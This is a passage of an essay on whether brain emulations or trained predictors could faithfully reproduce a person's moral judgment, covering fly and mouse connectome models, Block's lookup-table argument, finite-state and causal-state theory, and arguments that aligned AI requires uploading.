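They then used the model to predict which neurons respond to particular tastes, which ones a fly needs to start feeding, and which ones can trigger feeding movements. They compared these predictions with recordings and with experiments in which researchers silenced or activated the same neurons in living flies. They also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Across 164 predictions, the model was right 91% of the time. The grooming results are especially good evidence because the researchers had set the model's one fitted number to match feeding. Still, the model is crude. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, it has no electrical synapses, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals.

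Lappalainen and colleagues fitted many more parameters. Their 2024 model covers about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, arranged in 721 repeating columns. They took the wiring from connectomes. They set each cell type's time constants, resting voltages and connection strengths by training the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips, without showing it any recordings of neurons. The Transmitter reports that the team built 50 such models, whose activity agreed almost entirely with data from 26 studies of living flies. For example, the models correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Performance depended heavily on having the correct wiring and connection signs.

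At a finer scale, connectome models do less well. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University recorded from cells in the medulla, part of the fly's visual system. Models could largely predict whether a cell prefers light or dark spots, but their predictions didn't always match the recordings. Many models assume that larger neurons respond to a proportionally larger part of the visual field, but the flies' neurons didn't follow that rule. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, which makes sense from a distance but not dot by dot. A human emulation with similar accuracy might reproduce Ana's horror of torture but be unreliable on questions where she was nearly evenly divided.

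The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly. The largest piece of its brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, researchers had corrected the tracing of about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Models of mouse cortex therefore rely on estimated wiring. The Allen Institute's 2020 model has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, and its builders tuned the connections to match recordings. When researchers later compared the model with a different electrical measurement, the two were inconsistent until the researchers adjusted the connections again and added feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

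Nobody can record every neuron in a brain as big as a mouse's, because existing microscopes can't resolve single cells much deeper than a millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, then using that relationship to fill in the missing values for larger brains. An emulation of Ana would then contain a predictor, trained on other brains, that infers how a synapse behaves from its shape and chemistry. This is much better than predicting her opinions about copies from other people's opinions, because researchers could test its predictions about synapses on millions of them. But any error in the learned relationship could affect synapses throughout her brain in the same direction, like the systematic errors that Yudkowsky worried about.

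### The fly that Eon Systems built

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more carefully describes the fly as a combination of existing models.

Most of the brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, and Lappalainen and colleagues' model provides the vision. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The program runs in a loop:

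1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Eon's engineers picked the output neurons by hand, using published research on what each one does. Two of them control turning, for example, and another controls forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. The brain model's commands go to controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate walking flies, so the model doesn't coordinate the legs. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating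 the engine.

Eon says it chose some of the links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily", and it describes the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because that activity has little effect on what the fly does. It also acknowledges that a time step of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing, so hunger or recent mating doesn't change how the virtual fly reacts, as it would in a real one. Eon also says the results don't prove that wiring alone can account for all of a fly's behaviour.

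Critics think the video is poor evidence about the brain model itself. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body which can already balance, walk and groom will turn almost any input into fly-like behavior, and might even turn random noise into steps. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in this way. He adds that Eon hasn't published enough detail to show that its network does better. Philip Shiu, who led the whole-brain model and now runs engineering at Eon, agrees that the result is not a full copy of a fly and suggests calling it an embodied model.

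This means the video adds little to the tests that Shiu and colleagues had already run on the brain model alone, but does not invalidate those tests.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how badly realistic movement can mislead by connecting a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body and training the combination to walk. They began the project the previous December and released it about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

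The worm network includes all 302 of the worm's neurons. Brunton and colleagues set the connection strengths from the number of synapses and the signalling chemicals, and never trained them. The fly body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers routed these signals at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical might have received the angle of a fly's knee.

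A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and set the forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained it by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that gave it a higher score the more closely the fly's movements matched those of real walking flies.

The sphinx walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The activity of its worm neurons rose and fell in time with the steps because the moving legs were driving them through the sensors, so this rhythm wasn't evidence that the neurons controlled the walk. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model, and that it isn't an emulation because its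 parts have lost their biological meaning.

It works because all the learning happens in the decoder. The worm network only mixes the sensor signals into many changing patterns, and the decoder learns to extract useful commands from them. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would work equally well, although their paper doesn't report trying one. The editors of *eLife*, which published the paper in August, judged the evidence for its basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests using random networks as a routine control. If a shuffled connectome produces the same behaviour, that behaviour isn't evidence that the original connectome is right.

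Behaviour can still be good evidence about a brain model when no trained component between the model and the test could compensate for the model's faults. Shiu and colleagues' model had only one fitted number, so fitting it could do little to mask errors in the wiring. Training the sphinx's decoder could easily have masked such errors.

The same thing could happen with an emulated person. Ana's emulation would need some way of turning activity in her speech areas into words. Suppose engineers don't know how her brain controls her mouth, so they train a decoder on recordings of her talking and on her 10,000 answers. A powerful decoder could learn to answer like Ana even from a simulation of somebody else's brain, as long as that brain's activity carried enough information about the question. It would match her on familiar subjects, but on votes for copies it would behave like any other learned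 predictor, while her family believed they were consulting her brain. Engineers could check for this with Cowley's control, by training the same kind of decoder on another person's brain. If it sounded just as much like Ana, they would know the answers were coming from the decoder.

### Circuits that match until conditions change

The problem remains if we inspect the brain model itself instead of its behaviour. Marder's laboratory has studied for decades a small group of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Different crabs produce very similar rhythms, although the strengths of the underlying currents and connections can differ several-fold between crabs, because the differences compensate for each other. When the researchers push the temperature or acidity well outside the normal range, the rhythms break down in different ways in different animals.

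As a simplified example, suppose a circuit's output is its total excitation minus its total inhibition. Suppose also that warming the circuit raises excitation by 20% and inhibition by 40%, while a drug blocks 20% of the inhibition.

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 10 | 30 |
| Inhibition | 5 | 25 |
| Normal output | 5 | 5 |
| Output when warmed | 5 | 1 |
| Output with the drug | 6 | 10 |

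Anyone who recorded only the normal output could fit either circuit perfectly. Warming leaves the first unchanged and nearly silences the second.

So free parameters in a brain model make emulation underdetermined too. Zanichelli and colleagues raise this concern about the Blue Brain Project, which built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex. Its builders inferred which neurons connect from how close their branches came, then tuned the model to match recordings. Since different settings could have produced similar activity, the match doesn't show that they found the rat's own settings. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they recommend experiments that disturb particular neurons and measure what happens.

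Fitting many models, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, helps show whether a prediction depends on which fitted values are right. If 50 models with different values make the same prediction, it probably doesn't. But all 50 could still be wrong for the same reason, such as missing electrical synapses.

Rival predictors of Ana can agree about promises and disagree about votes for copies, because their data cover some subjects and not others. Emulations fitted to her normal brain activity might handle both subjects equally well, but they would tend to disagree with one another when the physical condition of her brain changed. That could happen if the question frightened her, or if she were exhausted or feverish, since these states alter the brain's chemistry. Mandelbaum quotes two prominent connectome researchers who note that drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably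 without changing the connectome at all.

Unlike people who train predictors, modellers can also warm a piece of living tissue or add a drug to it and measure the result. This would immediately distinguish the two circuits in the table, but nobody can do it to Ana's neurons after her death. At best, researchers could measure similar cells from other people and assume that hers would have behaved the same way.

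### Life as an emulation

Even if modellers had copied her brain perfectly, Ana's judgment could change because of what was around it.

Mandelbaum thinks that supplying a body is a fairly small obstacle compared with copying a brain, because it only means adding inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with. That may be true of eyes and hands, but glands are harder. The adrenal glands and sex organs release steroids that act on the brain, and Mandelbaum cites research linking testosterone, cortisol and serotonin to aggression. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in flies, hunger changes the temperature an animal prefers, and mating changes a female's receptivity for some time afterwards. An emulated Ana with no hormones, or with constant hormone levels, might judge punishment differently from the living Ana, although nobody has tested anything like this in a person.

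Mandelbaum has a more radical worry, that an emulation might not want anything. Some motivations seem to involve feelings. If feelings depend on biological chemistry, as one theory of consciousness holds, a copied wiring diagram might have none, and would then have no reason to think a question through or even to answer it. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the theory is true. The objection is strongest against copying the wiring diagram alone. An emulation that also reproduced what the chemicals do to each neuron should still produce the behaviour that goes with caring about something, whether or not it felt anything.

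Linssen and Koene say that, with enough computing power, an emulation could run at almost any speed, faster or slower than real time. At 1,000 times normal speed, Ana could finish a month's reflection in 43 minutes. But if her questioner paused for five seconds before replying, she would experience an 83-minute wait. She couldn't have an ordinary conversation with living people, so she would spend the month in isolation unless other emulations ran at her speed.

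Isolation changes animals. Zanichelli and colleagues mention research in which flies kept alone became more aggressive, slept badly and moved differently. Flies aren't people, and an emulated person could have books and memories for company, but answers from an isolated Ana would still be a doubtful guide to what she would have concluded after a month among friends. Running her at normal speed would avoid the isolation but lose the advantage of speed.

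Ana's emulation would also know what had happened to her, unless someone deceived her. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. This change needn't be an error in the emulation, since the living Ana might have changed in the same way if she had found herself in a computer. But it could make the emulation a worse record of Ana's earlier judgment. Her questioners could restart her from the same saved state before each question, so that she never had long to change. This would work better for first reactions than for considered answers, and it would raise the question of whether they were mistreating her. Linssen and Koene note that people don't agree on the moral status of emulations.

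### How to test an emulation

Carboncopies argues that task performance is the wrong measure of an emulation. A robot succeeds if it finds its way through a maze by any method, but an emulated fly has to produce the patterns of activity found in a living fly, even when idle. Carboncopies asks whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, and whether it carries the memories of a particular animal. It calls a digital fly without those memories a generic model.

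Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests at two levels. Tests of the network compare measures such as how often neurons fire, how the timing of their spikes is related, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Tests of behaviour cover memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, and include questions about the person's past. The emulation should match the original, including any conditions such as dyslexia, so a higher score isn't necessarily better.

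The tests would also help engineers choose settings. Every simulation advances in time steps, and steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially, but halving their length roughly doubles the computation. Engineers could test two versions with different step lengths and see whether the results differ. Linssen and Koene concede that there is no agreed battery of tests or passing score, and that passing even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. They suggest running the tests immediately after the upload, before a new way of life has changed the person.

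Few of the network tests would be possible for Ana, because nobody recorded her brain while she was alive. Her 10,000 answers could still help test the emulation, as long as the engineers hadn't already used them to fit it. If she would have agreed with her own earlier answers 80% of the time, a faithful emulation should match them about 80% of the time. A much lower rate would reveal a fault, and a much higher one might mean that a decoder had been fitted to her recorded answers.

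Such a test would still cover only the subjects and circumstances of the original questions. A better test would use volunteers who plan to have their brains preserved. While they were alive, researchers could ask them strange questions, including Ana's about copies, and keep the answers sealed. Some questions could be asked when the volunteers were rested and others when they were hungry, tired or had spent days alone. If the technology ever arrived, the emulations would have to reproduce the sealed answers and how those answers changed with the volunteers' condition. Zanichelli and colleagues want a similar test in animals, to check how emulations respond to controlled disturbances as well as how well they predict ordinary activity.

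## Could a predictor match an emulation on every question without copying the brain?

Suppose a predictor of Ana passed every test her questioners could devise, including sealed questions about copies and questions for a hungry or exhausted Ana. It would give each answer as often as she would, in any circumstances. Trained models are far from this, but in principle a predictor that good could work without containing a copy of her brain in any form.

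### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up what to say. Its programmers start with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. They keep the conversations in which one party's remarks make sense. To make those remarks convincing, they give that party a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha.

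When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the visitor replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for an hour, whatever the visitor types. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

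A similar table could be a record of Ana. It would list every possible conversation with her, up to a chosen length, and give a probability for each of her possible replies. Block considers a closely related case in which programmers work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her. For Ana, the programmers could run a perfect emulation on every conversation, write down the results, and delete the emulation. The table would then match the emulation on every question within that length without doing any of the emulation's processing.

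The idea extends beyond typing. Block argues that an intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera, passing on pictures made of a limited number of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of such pictures can arrive in an hour, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a response to each. Block concludes that a robot programmed this way could match everything a person does.

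### Why nobody could build the table

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, or about 10⁴³⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the realistic texts alone would still far outnumber the atoms. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. On that estimate, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰ realistic texts of 100 words, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

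Block anticipated this objection and put the number of hour-long conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single unintelligent machine with that capacity refutes the definition, even if nobody could ever build it. Block added that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, and the tapes could then perhaps fit inside a head.

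Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues against the speculation about matter. Current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. For the observable universe, the limit is about 10¹²⁰ bits. There are about that many possible texts of 400 bits, which is about 80 words or 24 seconds of speech. Even if the limit were a thousand orders of magnitude higher, a memorizing machine would run out of room after about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

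The time is so short because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Doubling the storage allows only one more bit of conversation, or a fifth of a word. Shieber (2014) works out how the longest test such a machine could pass depends on the size of its storage and how densely it holds information, in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*.

A predictor that anyone could build therefore needs a general method, one that uses the same parts to answer many different questions, including ones nobody entered in advance. Ana's brain, with only about 100 trillion synapses, shows that a compact method exists. The size argument rules out only memorizing, so it doesn't show how many other compact methods there are or whether they resemble hers.

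### Different methods with the same results

Two programs can put a shuffled pack of 52 cards in order by different methods. One repeatedly finds the lowest remaining card and sets it aside, which takes 1,326 comparisons between cards. The other splits the pack in half, splits each half again until it has single cards, then merges the pieces in order, which takes at most 249 comparisons.

A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, too many for any program to store, so both programs must use a general method. Both return the same result every time, so someone who saw only the sorted packs could not tell which program had sorted them. A sorting program doesn't even need to compare cards with each other, because it can put each card straight into its own labelled slot.

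In the same way, a compact predictor could reach Ana's verdicts by steps that have no counterpart in her brain. But the three sorting programs must all somehow take account of where every card was, or they would put some packs in the wrong order. The mathematics of simple machines specifies exactly what systems with the same results must have in common.

### What every exact predictor must keep track of

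A finite machine has a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its state and the input together determine its output. Suppose for now that Ana is such a machine and that chance plays no part in her answers.

A history here means everything that has happened to Ana so far in a conversation. If a predictor is in the same state after two different histories, it will respond in the same way to whatever comes next. If Ana would respond differently to some continuation, however long, after those two histories, the predictor must get at least one of her responses wrong. An exact predictor must therefore be in different states after any two histories that could ever lead Ana to respond differently to the same continuation.

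The smallest exact predictor has one state for each group of histories that would lead to the same answers under every continuation. Edward Moore, in 1956, and John Myhill and Anil Nerode soon afterwards proved versions of the result that this machine is unique except for the names of its states.

Suppose visitors ask Ana whether a debtor who needs more time should get it. She normally says yes. If she catches the visitor in a lie, she says no until the visitor apologises. After a second lie, she says no even if the visitor apologises.

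| Ana's state | Her answer about the debtor | After a lie | After an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lied to | Yes | Lied to once | No change |
| Lied to once | No | Lied to twice | Forgiving |
| Forgiving | Yes | Lied to twice | No change |
| Lied to twice | No | No change | No change |

The smallest machine that answers as Ana does has exactly these four states. An Ana who has never been lied to and an Ana who has forgiven one lie both say yes, so a single question can't distinguish them. But if the visitor then lies, apologises and asks again, the first will say yes and the second will say no. Any exact predictor must therefore keep track of the forgiven lie, even while it doesn't affect her answers.

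The predictor can do this in any way that works, such as storing a number from 1 to 4, spreading the information over millions of units, or keeping a transcript and rereading it before each answer, as a language model can. A transcript easily meets the requirement because it records the lie along with everything else. So the theorem restricts what a predictor may forget but gives little guidance on how to use the information it keeps.

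An exact predictor may also track more than it needs to. If it recorded whether the visitor had said good morning, it would have eight states and give the same answers as before. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a similar example of two machines, one with two states and one with five, that behave identically when observed from outside. Each reachable state of a larger exact machine corresponds to one state of the smallest exact machine, although several may correspond to the same state.

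Ana's brain is also a larger machine in this sense, because countless arrangements of her neurons would lead to the same answers for the rest of her life. An emulation may keep many of the differences between these arrangements, but an exact predictor can leave them all out.

### When chance affects the answer

Real people's answers vary, so the argument needs a version with probabilities. The physicists James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi supply one in *Computational Mechanics*. They put two pasts in the same group if

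P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2) for every possible future.

*Causal blankets* (2020) describes causal states as the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps full predictive power, so merging any two of the groups would make some predictions worse.

Crutchfield and Shalizi measure a predictor's memory as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the time it spends in each state. If Ana's answers depended only on whether someone had lied to her, and someone had in 10% of cases, a predictor would need 0.47 bits of memory on average. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) states that a machine built on causal states stores less information than any other optimal predictor.

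These states don't have to match anything in the person's head. Suppose Ana begins each conversation in a strict or a lenient mood, with equal probability, and stays in it throughout. She gives a harsh verdict 80% of the time in a strict mood and 20% of the time in a lenient one. A predictor is given only her verdicts, so it has to infer her mood from them by Bayes' rule.

| Harsh verdicts in a row so far | Probability that she is in a strict mood | Probability that the next verdict is harsh |
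|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 79.1% |

The last column keeps rising towards 80% but never reaches it, so each row needs its own causal state. The predictor therefore needs infinitely many states to be exact in conversations of any length, even though Ana has only two moods.

A record that only has to answer as Ana would, without stating the odds in advance, could work with two states by picking a mood at random at the start and answering accordingly. The rule for exact records is therefore looser for people whose answers involve chance than for machines without chance. If two histories give Ana's future answers different probabilities, the record must either be in different states after them or have different probabilities of being in the same states.

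*Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* describes the causal states and the transitions between them as capturing all of a source's internal structure. That seems too strong for a person known only through their answers, since none of the predictor's infinitely many states is a mood. *Causal blankets* makes a more cautious claim, that causal states reliably show what would have happened if things had been different only when the whole system is observable, and otherwise show only what predicts what. *Computational Mechanics* also uses "causal" in a deliberately weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first.

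### Every possible question, or only those people ask

Crutchfield and Shalizi's definition describes a process that runs without input, but Ana responds to visitors. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to an agent that receives inputs. Two histories belong together if the agent would respond to every possible sequence of future inputs with the same probabilities after either one.

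Baltieri and colleagues also define a model that compares histories only over the inputs that actually occur, which can be much smaller than one that covers every possible input. In their example, a model of an agent's surroundings needs infinitely many states to cover everything an agent might do, but only five to cover what one particular simple agent does, plus a sixth to indicate that the model doesn't apply. They define the corresponding model of an agent by swapping the roles of agent and surroundings.

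If none of Ana's visitors ever lied, a predictor with a single state could match her in every conversation about the debtor by always answering yes. It would contain no information about how she treats liars. In Baltieri and colleagues' construction, the first lie would produce a special symbol marking it as outside the model. An ordinary trained predictor has no such symbol unless someone adds one, so it would probably keep answering yes.

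A predictor therefore has to keep track of Ana's states because it must match her on every possible question, including those nobody will ask. Even a predictor that does very well on the conversations that happen may lack states that she would need in others.

### When is a perfect predictor an emulation?

An exact predictor has to preserve every difference in Ana's history that could affect her answers, but it doesn't need to have anything else in common with her brain. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on the definition of emulation.

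| What an emulation must share with the brain | Would an exact predictor qualify? |
|---|---|
| Its answers to every sequence of inputs | Yes, and so would Block's table, up to its maximum length |
| Its answer-relevant states and the changes between them, where many brain states may count as one | The smallest exact machine would, if chance plays no part; larger ones might not |
| All its states and the rule that links them, matched one to one | Almost certainly not, because the brain has many states that make no difference to its answers |
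| Its mechanism, such as neurons and their connections | No, unless the predictor happened to work in the same way |

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition requires the one-to-one match, so under it an exact predictor would be a simulation of Ana but not an emulation. Every practical brain emulation relies on something like the looser, many-to-one standard, though that standard may seem too generous. A model of Ana's neurons ignores most of the molecules in them, so many arrangements of molecules correspond to one state of the model. The modellers assume that the lost differences don't matter much. The smallest exact machine merges as many states as it can while still giving the same answers.

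What an exact predictor must reproduce also depends on what counts as a question and an answer. The two programs that compare cards give identical sorted packs, but they are not equivalent if the time taken counts as part of the output. If Ana's hesitation before answering is part of her reply, the predictor must reproduce that too. If she can be questioned while feverish or sedated, it must track whatever in her brain determines how she would respond to those conditions.

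At the extreme, suppose the inputs include electrical stimulation of any neuron and the outputs include recordings from any neuron. A predictor that matched Ana on all of these would have to track almost everything her neurons were doing, so the behavioural definition would require nearly as much as the mechanistic one. A record of her moral judgment needs to cover far less than this, but more than the answers she types when calm and healthy. It should also cover her judgments when she is exhausted and after she has thought for a month.

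### Does it matter how the answers come about?

Some philosophers, among whom Shieber counts Daniel Dennett, think that behaviour settles whether something has a mind. Shieber says they treat intelligence like fluency in Italian. If someone has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that they are only pretending to be fluent. Opponents of this view think intelligence is more like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so somebody can have the symptoms without the illness.

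Block, one of the opponents, supports his view with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game, so in effect they play each other. His games look brilliant but are no evidence that he can play chess. The cleverness of the answers in Block's table likewise comes from the people who wrote it.

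Block accepts that a mind could work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who behave just like us and write for our journals, but whose minds use quite different methods. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking everything up, are too simple to count as thought. A compact predictor that reached Ana's answers in its own way might therefore be more like a Martian than like the lookup table.

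*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's memorizing machine, not its inner workings, shows that it is unintelligent. Shieber takes a middle position, granting that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a memorizing machine large enough to pass enough unrestricted tests couldn't fit in the universe, so a machine that did pass them would almost certainly not be relying on memorization. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument against the test fails.

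Block's view could also count against emulations. Near the end of his paper, he considers a computer that calculates the changes in all your neurons and controls a robot that behaves exactly as you do. He suggests the computer is arguably not intelligent, because it manipulates descriptions of your thinking without thinking. Shieber objects that this is hard to distinguish from John Searle's view that no program could think merely by manipulating symbols. Block told Shieber in 2002 that the claim went too far, although it might be literally true because of its qualifications.

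The dispute matters less for a record of judgment. A family that wants to know how Ana would have voted needs her answer, with the right probability, and a table of her replies would supply it as well as an emulation would. A record is meant to pass on someone else's judgment, although doing so would be a fault in a chess player. The inner process matters if people want to know more than her answer, such as whether Ana is still thinking or whether it would be wrong to delete her. It also matters as evidence that the answers are accurate, because nobody can check them all.

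### Checking for an exact match

Moore's paper also explains why questioning a machine can't by itself establish an exact match, which is another case of underdetermination. If a family tried only conversations of up to 1,000 remarks, they could not rule out a machine that matched Ana for the first 1,000 remarks and answered no to every later one.

Such a machine needs extra states to count the remarks, so a limit on its size helps. The MIT notes explain that a machine with at most K states can get to any state it can reach in fewer than K steps. A tester who can reset the machine and try every sequence of K inputs will therefore visit every reachable state.

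Confirming that two such machines match takes somewhat longer tests. Suppose we pool their states, at most 2K, and group together those that no one-step test can tell apart. Longer tests may split these groups further. Once adding a step splits nothing, longer tests won't either, so every step added before then must create at least one new group. If there is any difference to find, the one-step tests or the first split produce at least two groups. There can be at most 2K groups, so the splitting ends by step 2K − 1.

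In the example of the debtor, K is 4 and there are three kinds of input: a lie, an apology and the question. Trying all 2,187 sequences of seven inputs would show whether a predictor with at most four states always matches Ana. But if just 300 bits in her brain could affect her answers, she would have up to 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰. A predictor running on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has at most about 2^(128 billion) states, a limit too large to be useful for testing.

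Random sampling is practical but establishes less. Shieber calculates that a machine that would respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of passing more than 75% of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. Passing that many is excellent evidence of general competence. But a predictor that was wrong about one question in a million would answer 1,000 random questions correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes might all be about copies.

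Programmers avoid this difficulty with sorting programs by proving from the code that the program puts every list in order. They can do this because it is easy to state exactly what a sorted list is. Proving that a predictor always matches Ana would require an equally exact statement of what she would say, and the most obvious candidate is a perfect emulation of her brain.

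## Do trained predictors come to contain a model of the person they predict?

An exact predictor of Ana would have to keep track of everything in her history that could change her answers. Training never produces an exact predictor. It lowers the average penalty on a limited set of answers, and a model can achieve a low penalty while tracking much less than Ana does, or tracking something else.

### Upload necessity

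In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the researcher Cole Wyeth defends a bold view of what results from training an AI system to pursue one person's goals. "Weak upload necessity" is the claim that it is very hard in practice to make such a system smarter than the person without building it around an emulation of them. "Strong upload necessity" is the claim that no other kind of system could be perfectly faithful to the person. Wyeth finds even the strong version reasonably plausible.

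The essay's main example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI system learns a person's goals from the person's behaviour. If such a system worked for Ana, it would build a model of her and consult it before every important decision. As its tasks became more varied, it would need to predict her preferences on more subjects. Wyeth expects the model to grow into a full emulation, though it could leave out some details, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing. Wyeth thinks the schemes of this kind that succeed will probably do so because their models grow in this way, but doesn't claim that every such scheme will succeed.

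In the discussion below the essay, Wyeth suggests that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's mind, so that working them out exactly means more or less running the mind. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. For example, Wyeth wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else solved them. Wyeth also points out that many clever people have failed to find another convincing way to align AI. That is weak evidence that there isn't one, because people have failed for a long time at many things that turned out to be possible.

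Wyeth knows of no conclusive mathematical argument for or against the claim, and would like to see a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves. As a possible counterexample, Wyeth accepts that a very dedicated altruist, whose values hardly refer to the altruist, might be served just as well by an emulation of a like-minded friend. One commenter objected that any powerful program dealing with a person would come to model them accurately, whether or not it was on their side. Wyeth replied that upload necessity concerns programs that put such a model at the core of their decisions.

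Wyeth uses "emulation" loosely, describing any probabilistic program that behaves like a person as essentially an abstract brain simulation. Such a program might not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition.

### Working out what the person wants

A capable predictor might predict a person's choices without simulating their brain. Suppose Ana's family asks how she would have divided her savings between her niece and two charities after thinking about it for a month. An emulation would go through the month of thought. A predictor could instead infer what she cared about from her answers, then use its own planning ability to find the division that best served those aims. AI safety researchers have debated whether predictors would work this way, since simulating a person at the level of physics would take far too much computing power.

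A rough model of how people like Ana react would get most of her quick verdicts right, so a predictor may not need to model her brain or plan its thinking to predict them. Long deliberation is different, because a person who thinks for weeks keeps deciding what to think about next. A predictor that followed useless lines of thought would run out of time before it reached her conclusion. To predict two weeks of someone's research, it would have to choose its lines of thought about as well as the researcher does, though its steps could be quite different.

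Such a predictor could plan very well but be mediocre at working out what Ana wanted. It would do well wherever her aims were obvious, which might include all the cases anyone had tested. On an unusual question, it could produce a competent plan for something she never wanted. It would also tend to leave out her mistakes. Park and colleagues' simulated players made more profitable choices than the people they represented, as one would expect if a model used its own good judgment instead of reproducing the person's, though there are other possible explanations.

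### Why predicting can be harder than answering

Yudkowsky has compared a predictor of people to an alien actress, who must be smarter than you to predict what you will do. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* explains the argument by distinguishing sampling from predicting.

Each run of a perfect emulation of Ana, including the chance events in her brain, would produce one answer she might have given. A predictor in training has to output a probability, and getting one from the emulation means running it many times and counting the answers. If she would say yes 70% of the time, the typical error after N runs is √(0.21/N), so it takes about 2,100 runs to reduce that error to one percentage point.

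Longer replies are far harder to handle, because a language model has to give a probability for each next word. A crude way to estimate those probabilities from the emulation is to run it many times and see which word comes next whenever it happens to produce the same opening. If English carries about five bits per word, a particular 50-word opening turns up about once in 2²⁵⁰ runs, or roughly 10⁷⁵. Better methods also tend to become impractical as the number of possibilities grows.

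Training can't avoid the need for probabilities by scoring samples, because a mismatch with Ana's one reply doesn't show that the sample was a bad prediction. That need makes the learner's task harder than imitating her. Wyeth accepts this argument, and also accepts that a mind more capable than the person's might develop inside the learner. It is unclear whether that mind would have goals beyond predicting. The argument doesn't show that it would judge moral questions more wisely than Ana, because the extra work goes into inferring things about her. A predictor that is only roughly accurate can also avoid most of that work.

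Wyeth replies that sampling and predicting would be equally hard for a deterministic person. If Ana's answer followed with certainty from her circumstances, a single run of the emulation would give both the answer and its probability, 100%. Training might then produce a plain simulation of her, because nothing cleverer would do better.

This reply works best on questions Ana has settled, such as whether torture is wrong, because every run of the emulation would condemn it. It works less well where noise in her brain decides the answer. Even if her answers are deterministic, the predictor can fail when its data leave out part of her state, such as a hidden mood. The reply therefore needs data that show her state at the time, which transcripts seldom do. Wyeth proposes using brain recordings.

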